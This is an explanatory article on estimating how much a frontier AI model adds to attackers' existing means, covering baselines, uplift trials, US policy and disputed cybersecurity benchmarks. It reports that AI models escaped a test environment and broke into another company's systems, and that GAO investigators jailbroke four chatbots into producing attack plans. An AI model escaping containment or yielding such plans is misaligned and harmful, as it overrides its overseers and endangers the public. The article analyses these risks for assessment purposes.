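# Assessing how much a frontier AI model adds to what hostile actors can already do

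## What marginal uplift is

Marginal uplift is how much a particular AI model adds to the ability of a person, group or state to cause a specified harm, compared with what they could do using everything else available to them. The term is used in assessing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These models can write software, find security flaws in it and answer technical questions about chemistry and biology, and attackers can use these abilities too. Companies that build the models have to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards, meaning the training, filters, access limits and monitoring intended to stop harmful use. Governments have to decide whether to restrict the models. Both decisions depend heavily on the counterfactual, which is what would happen if the model were not available.

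Denying an attacker one model sometimes changes very little, because the attacker may switch to another. Several companies sell models of similar strength. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer can neither monitor their use nor withdraw them. A closed model runs only through its developer's service or an approved partner.

### Capability, uplift and marginal uplift

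A capability test measures what a model can do, such as solve 70 of 100 hacking exercises, but not how much it helps an attacker. Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to cause a specified harm that comes from using the model. Researchers usually measure it by comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an uplift study as an evaluation of how people perform on a task with and without AI assistance. Marginal uplift excludes any help the same actor could have got from another model, a search engine or a hired specialist.

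Some company safety policies refer to marginal uplift in their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The policy also describes uplift studies as controlled trials that compare a group with the model to a group without it. If the group without the model has only a search engine, but real attackers could download a rival model, the trial measures uplift but will tend to overstate the marginal uplift that the threshold refers to.

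A little notation keeps the two separate. Let A stand for the alternatives: the skills, tools, people, materials and other models that the actor can call on without the model in question. This set is the baseline. Let V(A) be the actor's chance of causing the specified harm with A, and V(A + M) the chance once model M joins the set. The marginal uplift of M is then

V(A + M) − V(A)

To see how the subtraction works, suppose a small criminal group wants to break into a hospital's network and lock its records within three months. The group has web search and ordinary hacking tools, and it could download an open-weight model, O. A company is about to release a stronger model, M.

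| What the group can use (illustrative figures) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Search and ordinary tools | 4% |
| Search, ordinary tools and O | 10% |
| Search, ordinary tools and M | 11% |
| All of these | 12% |

Compared with search and ordinary tools alone, M raises the chance from 4% to 11%, an uplift of seven percentage points. But the group can have O whether or not anybody releases M, so O belongs in A. V(A) is then 10%, V(A + M) is 12%, and the marginal uplift is two points. M can score far higher than O on a hacking test and still add little if the group's main difficulty is something the test doesn't cover, such as getting a first password out of a hospital employee.

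The same figures make responsibility hard to assign. Together, O and M add eight points to the group's chances, but M adds only two if O is already available, and O adds only one if M is. Either model would supply the other five, so both developers could truthfully report that their model adds little. Marginal uplift describes what a decision about one model would change, so it is a poor measure of how much danger a whole generation of similar models creates.

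### Ladders and gates

V is always a particular actor's chance of causing a particular harm, and the answer changes a great deal with the actor or the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in August 2026, illustrates this with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point past which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents only difficulty, so a higher gate does not necessarily lead to a worse outcome. The ladder is the resources and expertise the actor uses to try to reach the gate. Actors usually have some rungs already, such as money, infrastructure, materials, trained staff, legal authority or an audience, and a model can add others by writing code, explaining a method or finding out why an attempt failed.

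In the formula, A stands for the rungs the actor already has. Marginal uplift is largest where the model supplies the last missing rung. A rung the actor already has adds nothing to V(A), and neither does a new rung below a gap the actor still cannot cross. For example, CSIS points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material, and may generate propaganda without supplying people who trust the source.

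This makes it hard to give actors a fixed ranking by uplift. A novice has the most to learn from a model, but in biology or nuclear work usually lacks a laboratory or the materials. An expert already knows much of what the model could explain, and may gain mainly speed or help in a neighbouring specialism. A criminal group may have money and rented servers but lack a skilled programmer. A state may have nearly everything, in which case V(A) is close to its ceiling and leaves little room for uplift. On nuclear weapons, though, the order can reverse, because a novice with the same model stays at roughly zero while some states may gain more. CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors.

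The US standards agency, NIST, agrees on a narrower point. Its draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), treats the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities by a criminal organisation and by a nation state as two separate threat profiles. ("Dual-use foundation model" is the government's term for a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks.) The draft also tells assessors to consider how many malicious actors there may be, which is sensible because percentage points are misleading when the chance of success is low. A model that raised a novice's chance from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand would provide a marginal uplift of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but there could be a great many novices.

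An evaluation therefore has to be specific for its result to mean much. CSIS says it should specify the harmful outcome, the threshold for reaching it, the actor, and the steps toward that outcome that the actor can already complete. It should also identify the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It should include the human interventions and physical constraints that remain, and any help that the same capability gives defenders.

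Some of this is hard to express as a single probability. V reflects speed and scale only if the description of the harm includes a deadline and a size, which is why the hospital example specifies three months. Help to defenders is harder to include. A released model is available to hospitals as well as criminals, so a test against today's defences can overstate an attacker's chances after release. The ladder is also a simplification. It assumes an actor either reaches a gate or does not, but real attempts succeed or fail by degrees, and attackers who meet an obstacle often look for another route.

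### Where the idea came from

The concept took its current form in a debate over open-weight models. Critics feared that malicious users would strip the safeguards from published weights, which nobody could recall. Defenders of openness replied that much of the help these users would get from the models was already available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records that a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and others proposed judging open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or existing technologies. Marginal risk is broader than marginal uplift because it also includes how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do.

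Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the actor, establishes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and only then presents evidence of what open models add. The analyst then assesses how easily new defences could be built and states the uncertainties and assumptions. In their biology example, open models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the internet offers such information too, so the analyst has to compare the two. They checked seven published misuse analyses against the procedure and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make those studies wrong, but that the studies did not, on their own, demonstrate an increased marginal risk.

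In their own two trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a chosen person and older tools demanded more skill. The cybersecurity judgment applied to early 2024 and assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The comparison should be repeated before the earlier finding is applied to models of that kind.

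The US government took up the idea within months. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, examined open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions: it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, it was greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models, and it came from future open models over and above those already published. This test is demanding, and NTIA conceded that it was difficult to apply with current evidence. Most research examines models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may emerge only after its release. The agency concluded that the government should not restrict open weights at that time.

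Many of those who had urged NTIA to use the marginal test had an interest in the outcome. They included Meta, which publishes open-weight models, and the software company Databricks, which told the agency that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks. But supporters also included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats. NTIA also limited the argument, writing that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The invented figures for O and M show why this warning is needed. If each developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, the five shared points are never counted against anyone.

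NIST then extended the comparison from open models to closed ones. In the second draft of its misuse guidance, AI 800-1, it asks developers to measure the additional or novel risk a model introduces against existing models and other digital tools already available to threat actors. The accompanying January 2025 notice, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes since the first version of July 2024.

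California followed in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for expert advice in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk". It compared AI's risks with those society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. That baseline includes less than NTIA's, so a model that adds nothing to its rivals could still show a sizeable marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues also observed that there were no common standards for measuring how AI augments human capabilities. Policymakers had, in effect, adopted marginal risk before anyone had agreed how to measure it. Work on measurement continues. In November 2026 NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven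 Uplift* (2026), which requests comments on draft guidance by 22 February 2027.

### Who makes the assessments

The developer's own safety team normally has the closest view of a model because, as NIST notes, developers know most about its design and baseline capabilities. Developers can also act before release. Outside evaluators add independence and can help set standards for the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run joint tests with its American counterpart.

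That counterpart began as NIST's US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the name its earlier assessments carry. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence" (SI), which is described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). The centre works through voluntary agreements with companies, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads the unclassified evaluations of national-security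 risks and coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which co-authored *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with NIST and CISA. Government agencies can also examine sensitive misuse risks in classified settings, where they may draw on knowledge of real attackers that a company's safety team lacks.

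## Choosing the baseline an attacker already has

To estimate marginal uplift, an assessor first has to decide what to include in A, the attacker's set of alternatives. That decision can matter more than the testing. Reports on some prominent tests describe no comparison, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### The GAO test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

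ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once. Every chatbot resisted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around this with common techniques, and every chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

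The result is good evidence about safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 prompts with GAO and said its model had refused a third of them, answered a third harmlessly and redirected others toward something less harmful. The investigators still got what they wanted, so a high refusal rate may offer little protection against someone who keeps asking.

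The evidence on uplift is much weaker. GAO's summary describes no second team that planned the same attacks without AI, or with an open-weight model. Its only comparison is the claim that the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". This is plausible, and it could matter, because someone who would abandon a two-month project might finish one that took a day. But the summary gives no measurement to support "weeks or months". To get one, GAO would have needed similar people to work on the same scenarios without the chatbots, and experts to judge all the plans without knowing which came from AI. Even then, the measured time savings would apply only to planning, and an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the attack.

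The results could even suggest that each chatbot has low marginal uplift. Two produced bomb plans and two produced grid plans, so a user who couldn't get a plan from one could have tried another. But each chatbot was run only once, so nobody can tell which of the four helped most. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models.

In a March 2026 letter, Representative August Pfluger and his co-signatories had already asked GAO a question closer to the uplift question, which was what is known about how AI has changed the ability of violent extremists to conduct terrorist activities (Pfluger, 2026). GAO told MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, that it had accepted the request and was waiting for staff before starting.

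### From search engines to future models

The lowest baseline in common use is a search engine and some textbooks. Researchers have used it in trials with volunteers. CSIS cites a biology study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. This baseline gives the highest estimates because they include help that any chatbot could have given. It is the right baseline for measuring what AI as a whole has changed, but it is out of date for a decision about one new model, since almost anyone planning an attack in 2026 can use a chatbot.

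A developer can compare a new model with older ones, including its own previous release, much as NTIA did with open models. This comparison lowers the estimate of what the new model adds, and the estimate can stay low for release after release while many small increases in capability add up. An assessor can guard against this by keeping a second baseline fixed at some past date.

The best open-weight model is an attacker's most reliable alternative because no company can revoke access to it. That makes it a natural baseline for deciding whether to restrict a closed model. Using it lowers the estimate of what the closed model adds, but by less if open models lag far behind or if the assessor makes little effort to get the best out of the open model. Testing the open model poorly will make the closed model look more dangerous than it is.

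Rival closed models are harder to place because so much depends on their safeguards. A rival that reliably refuses adds nothing to A, so the estimate for the new model stays high. This assumption is reasonable for a casual user who gives up after a refusal. Anthropic uses rival models as a baseline in the filters on its frontier model, Claude Fable 5. It wants to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It considers searches for flaws that those models can already find low risk, but still blocks many of them as a precaution. It does not specify whether the other models have their safeguards on.

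An assessor who thinks jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) are easy will include rival models' full capabilities in the baseline. The GAO results support the view that jailbreaks are easy, at least for people with some skill and persistence. With this baseline, uplift falls to nearly zero whenever several companies sell models of similar strength. But the assessor has to treat the new model and its rivals alike. Comparing a jailbroken new model with rivals that still refuse will exaggerate uplift, and the reverse comparison will hide it. A developer that points to its rivals' weak safeguards is also assuming that the rivals will not fix them.

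In cybersecurity, the baseline should also include specialised tools. Anthropic lists scanners, which check systems for known flaws; fuzzers, which feed programs malformed input until something breaks; and public exploit frameworks, which package ready-made attacks. An attacker with money can also hire an expert. These options may greatly lower the estimate of what a model adds for organised criminals. They help a lone novice less, because the novice may not understand what a fuzzer has found and has to find a willing, discreet expert.

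For a hostile state, the baseline includes whatever its own agencies have developed in secret. Counting this can bring the estimate of what the model adds close to zero, but hardly anyone outside the intelligence services can confirm or rebut an official who relies on it. Even if a state already has a good secret tool, a model that let the same staff run ten operations at once would still add something.

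An assessor may even count models that will probably be released within months. This makes sense when deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile, because the restriction may only delay the attacker. How much counting these models lowers the estimate depends on the deadline in the description of the harm. A model released in April belongs in A if the attack is planned for the following year, but not if it is planned for January of the same year.

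### Why availability comes in degrees

An available tool may be of little use to a particular attacker. Model weights may be free, but running a large model takes expensive hardware and someone who can set it up. Renting the hardware costs less but leaves a payment record. Closed models need no hardware from the attacker, but the company running the model can check identities, monitor conversations and suspend accounts. According to ABC News, one leading AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, so the company could evidently see what they were doing. An attacker worried about being monitored may prefer a weaker model on a private machine.

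Anthropic distinguishes expertise in hacking from expertise in getting around a model's safeguards, and an attacker may have either without the other. The company also gives less weight to a jailbreak that yields many answers when only some of them work, because the attacker then needs enough expertise to identify the ones that do. GAO cautions that the time to get results could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Someone who had never tried to jailbreak a chatbot might take much longer than GAO's investigators did.

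Probabilities can capture some of this. In the earlier example, a criminal group wants to lock a hospital's records, and the models are the open-weight model O and the new model M. Suppose there is also a rival closed model, R, that can do everything M can for this attack once the group has jailbroken R.

| What the group already has (illustrative figures) | Chance without M | Chance with M | Marginal uplift of M |
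|---|---|---|---|
| Search and ordinary tools | 4% | 11% | 7 points |
| Search, ordinary tools and O | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Search, ordinary tools, O and jailbroken R | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

M is the same model in every row. The zero assumes that the group can count on R. Suppose there is an even chance that R's developer notices the group and cuts it off before R has been any use. Without M, the group then has an 11% chance of success, halfway between 10% without R and 12% with it. If M's developer publishes the weights, nobody can cut the group off from M, so its chance with M is 12% and M adds one percentage point.

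If M is closed too, its developer may also catch the group. Say the chance is again even, and independent of what happens with R. The group then has a 75% chance of keeping at least one of the two models, and an 11.5% chance of success, so M adds half a point. More generally, if p is the chance that the group can use R and q the chance that it can use M, the marginal uplift in points is

2 × q × (1 − p)

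So a rival eliminates M's uplift only if p is 1. But the formula assumes independence. If the same careless mistake would expose the group to both companies, M is a poor backup and adds less than the formula implies.

### Log4Shell

Baselines also change over time. In its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it, so the jailbreak rates as more severe. The third is set today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and its rating drops to zero. Anthropic says the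 model's behaviour is ultimately the same in each case and the rating changes because the baseline has moved.

The reasoning is sound about the attacker's gain, but I doubt that the behaviour is the same, and other readers would too.

A model trained since December 2021 has very likely read about Log4Shell many times and may recognise the flaw, whereas a model at that time would have had to discover it. The finding that the model adds nothing therefore applies only to Log4Shell. It doesn't show whether the model could find the next flaw of the same kind, which no scanner yet detects. Testing that requires flaws that were unpublished when the model was trained. Log4Shell is also still dangerous, because attackers can exploit any server whose owner never fixed it, with or without the model.

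### Foreign availability in export law

US export control law has long contained a formal version of the baseline question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* gives exporters a way to argue that a national security control is pointless because the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, applies four criteria:

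- The item is "available-in-fact", meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quantity is large enough to make the US control ineffective. For a country such as Russia or China, this means enough to meet its military needs.
- The quality is comparable in function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

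Evidence can include catalogues, sales receipts, eyewitness accounts or an independent laboratory's comparison of the two products. The bureau adds information from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce. In cases that exporters bring, the Secretary has four months to decide. If all four criteria hold, the Secretary lifts the control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more. Meanwhile, the government has to try to negotiate an end to the supply with the countries it comes from. If the talks fail, the bureau has to remove the control.

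Parts of this procedure would improve many AI assessments. Quality depends on the purpose of the control, so a rival model with the same average test score would not automatically count as comparable if the worry was hacking. The rules also deal with the problem of many small steps, because the Secretary will not approve a licence on these grounds if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. In other ways the test fits AI badly. A chatbot from another American company would not count as a foreign source, however useful a foreign attacker found it. The quantity available also matters little for open weights, which anyone can copy without limit.

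In July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher applied the test to a common class of personal computer. He lifted controls over the Defense Department's objections after finding that the Soviet bloc could buy comparable machines elsewhere. But when President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the military control list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, he exempted them from mandatory foreign availability review, stating in his order that exporting them could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed.

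In January 2025 the Commerce Department built a simpler comparison into its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework did not control published weights, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models, without exporters having to submit evidence. Because the comparison was based on general power, it could still have exempted a closed model that was weaker overall but better at hacking. In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind it.

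## Testing whether other models can do the same in cybersecurity

After an assessor includes a rival model in the baseline, someone has to find out what it can do. In spring 2026, several capable teams compared other models with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they ran different tests. This happened even though cybersecurity should be the easiest field for such comparisons, since a computer can check whether a program crashes.

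### Keeping the comparison fair

In a fair comparison, every model gets the same task, starting information, tools and budget. The testers put equal effort into elicitation for each model, which means drawing out its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. They record which version of each model they used, because developers often change a model without changing its name.

It is hard to give every model an equal budget. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave each model 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They rejected a spending limit because some companies charge far more than others, and a time limit because a model can be slow when its provider is busy. In a similar benchmark, ExploitGym, a two-hour limit gave some models about eight times as many turns as others. Counting turns compares the models more fairly, but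 real attackers are limited by money and time. If a model costs ten times as much to match a rival's results, a state could still use it instead, but a small gang would struggle to afford it.

Uneven elicitation can badly distort a result. XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for flaws in clients' websites, had several models judge whether scripts were safe to run on a live site. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was right 90.1% of the time and Mythos Preview only 77.8%. But XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, so Ziegler treats Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 81.2%, as the better comparison. That puts Mythos Preview about three points behind instead of twelve.

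Giving every model the same set-up doesn't solve this. In one of Lee and Brumley's set-ups, the software sent automatic reminders when a model seemed stuck or was about to stop early. With reminders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed an intermediate stage of the attack on 22 bugs instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, and more of its runs ended early in technical failures. Lee and Brumley reported results separately for each set-up: common software with no help, the same software with reminders and, for GPT-5.5 alone, its developer's own command-line tool. An attacker would use whichever worked best, so the baseline should use the best result.

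### Anthropic's claim

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) for them. It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

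Anthropic's best evidence compares Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Given flaws already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 reached the third step of a five-step severity scale once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs. Both comparisons are reasonably like-for-like, but they leave out other companies' models, which an attacker could also use.

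Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. This reasoning depends on similar abilities not being widely available already.

Outsiders could not check most of the claim. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic kept their details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its files, which will let it prove later that it had them. Skeptics therefore concentrated on the few flaws that Anthropic had described, and two of these became the main test cases. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, that let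 an attacker crash a machine remotely.

### AISLE's test and Semgrep's

Within days, AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, had tried both on cheaper models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the flawed function, a self-contained block of code, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text companies use to measure a model's use.

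The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain of reasoning, though Kimi K2, another open-weight model, recovered part of it. The rankings also changed from task to task. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but declared the OpenBSD code secure. Fort concluded that the ability to discover flaws was already widely available, and that the advantage came more from the system around a model than from the model itself.

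Fort acknowledged the limits of the tests. He gave the models the right function at the start, often with hints, and the OpenBSD prompt pointed them towards the kind of arithmetic that causes the fault. The models had no tools and ran no code. When Fort asked them how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, several gave plausible answers, but none found Mythos Preview's solution, and nobody tested whether their answers worked. He called the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

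He defends the method by arguing that a good scaffold would isolate the function anyway. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the task and checks its results. Anthropic used one too. It had Mythos Preview rank the files in a project by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started separate copies of the model on different files. This narrowed the search only to individual files, and it used no knowledge of where the flaw was. AISLE knew which function to pick because Anthropic had already published that information. A scaffold without it would also have to pass the model a great many harmless functions.

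Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models without the hints in *Needles and haystacks* (2026): Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight runs on the whole file and eight on the single function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview | The whole program and tools to run it, with each copy assigned a file | Found and exploited | Found, in about 1,000 runs across the project |
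| Fort: eight cheaper models | The flawed function, with context and some hints | All eight found it | One recovered it in full |
| Semgrep: five models | The whole file, no hints | No complete answer | No complete answer |
| Semgrep: the same five | The flawed function, no hints | Two gave a partly complete answer in all eight runs | A few complete answers, none of them reliable |

This is strong evidence that the hints mattered, though some of the incomplete answers came close. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding in only one. Given the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven of eight runs, but named a different bug first each time. An attacker who read past the first item on the list would have done better than Semgrep's headline suggests. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, described the OpenBSD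 fault correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

Semgrep also gave each model only eight attempts at the file. A model that finds a flaw once in every ten runs has a 43% chance of missing it in all eight, but would almost certainly find it in a few hundred. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, so its test cannot show how often Mythos Preview would have succeeded in eight attempts at the same file.

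An assessor would want to know what a cheaper model finds if somebody spends $20,000 on it with a good scaffold and no hints, and neither experiment shows this. Another security company, Vidoc Security, reported that public models could reproduce Mythos findings in several programs "or at least get meaningful traction" on them. Most of the dispute is about the difference between reproducing a finding and getting traction on it. The published flaws are also becoming less useful as tests because, as with Log4Shell, any model trained since April 2026 may remember them.

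### The cost of false alarms

After AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the original code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Qwen3 32B raised one false alarm and Codestral raised two, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time.

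A test that contains only flawed code cannot detect this problem, because a model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would get full marks. In a real search nearly all the code is sound. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound functions. The number of false alarms is

(100,000 − 10) × 0.10 = 9,999

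The model returns 10 true findings and 9,999 false ones, so about one report in a thousand is real. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. Most of the models in AISLE's test had a false-alarm rate far above 10% on the one repaired function used to test them, although a single function is weak evidence of their average rate.

A good scaffold can greatly reduce this work. If it discards 99% of the false alarms and loses one of the ten real flaws, 109 reports remain and the specialist needs about 18 hours. For flaws that corrupt a computer's memory, a standard tool can automatically run the suspect input and confirm the error. With that check in place, Carlini and colleagues had not seen a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. AISLE's models could not run anything, so their false-alarm rates are probably higher than an attacker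 with ordinary tools would get.

A model that can write exploits can also check its own findings, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives partly to this. Confirmed flaws could help an attacker with little expertise more than a longer list of suspected ones would.

### Why the benchmarks disagreed

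Britain's AISI tests models on simulated networks. Its main exercise is a 32-step attack on a small company's network. The network has no active defences, and the attacker starts inside it. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at first scored about the same. Skeptics took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public without any obvious catastrophe.

However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing's partners received a stronger one in April. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second exercise, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first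 exercise about a quarter of the time, even if the two models were equally good at it. The second exercise makes the lead more believable, but its size is still uncertain.

AISI's shorter tasks had a different weakness. Both models scored close to the maximum, which doesn't rule out a large gap between them on harder tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

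XBOW's test left more room for strong models to score higher. It uses websites with known flaws and gives credit only when a model demonstrates a flaw on the live site. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the site's source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 depended on how XBOW measured the budget. Mythos Preview was only somewhat ahead when both models had the same number of actions, but far ahead when they had the same number of tokens. The lead disappeared when XBOW adjusted for estimated running cost, because a cheaper model could run for longer and get more accuracy for less money.

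ExploitBench produced the widest gap. Each of its 41 tasks starts from a known bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the models can see the developers' fix. Lee and Brumley scored how far each model got towards running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview achieved this on 18 bugs. GPT-5.5 achieved it on none with the shared software and on one with its developer's own tool. The other seven models, all publicly available, did not achieve it on any.

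Cost does not explain that result as it did XBOW's. A Mythos Preview attempt cost $204 on average and a GPT-5.5 attempt $51. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per bug, so GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $150 on a typical bug, and it never finished. On the bugs Mythos Preview solved, it typically succeeded in two attempts out of three, so a single attempt per bug, at about $50 more than GPT-5.5's three, would still have put it well ahead. Running out of turns does not generally explain the weaker models' failures either. More attempts with better scaffolding might have helped them, but nothing in the results suggests they were close.

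These findings are more consistent than the public argument implied, because finding a flaw, exploiting it, and attacking a network with known weaknesses are separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and concluded that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but that the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear.

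Some attackers need to be able to exploit flaws but not to find them. When a company publishes a fix, it also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, and many users take weeks to install the update. ExploitBench also starts with a known flaw. It doesn't test whether an attacker could make the exploit reliable on unfamiliar machines, hide it from security software and do something useful with it, so 18 out of 41 is not a success rate for real attacks.

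### One flaw in cURL and 271 in Firefox

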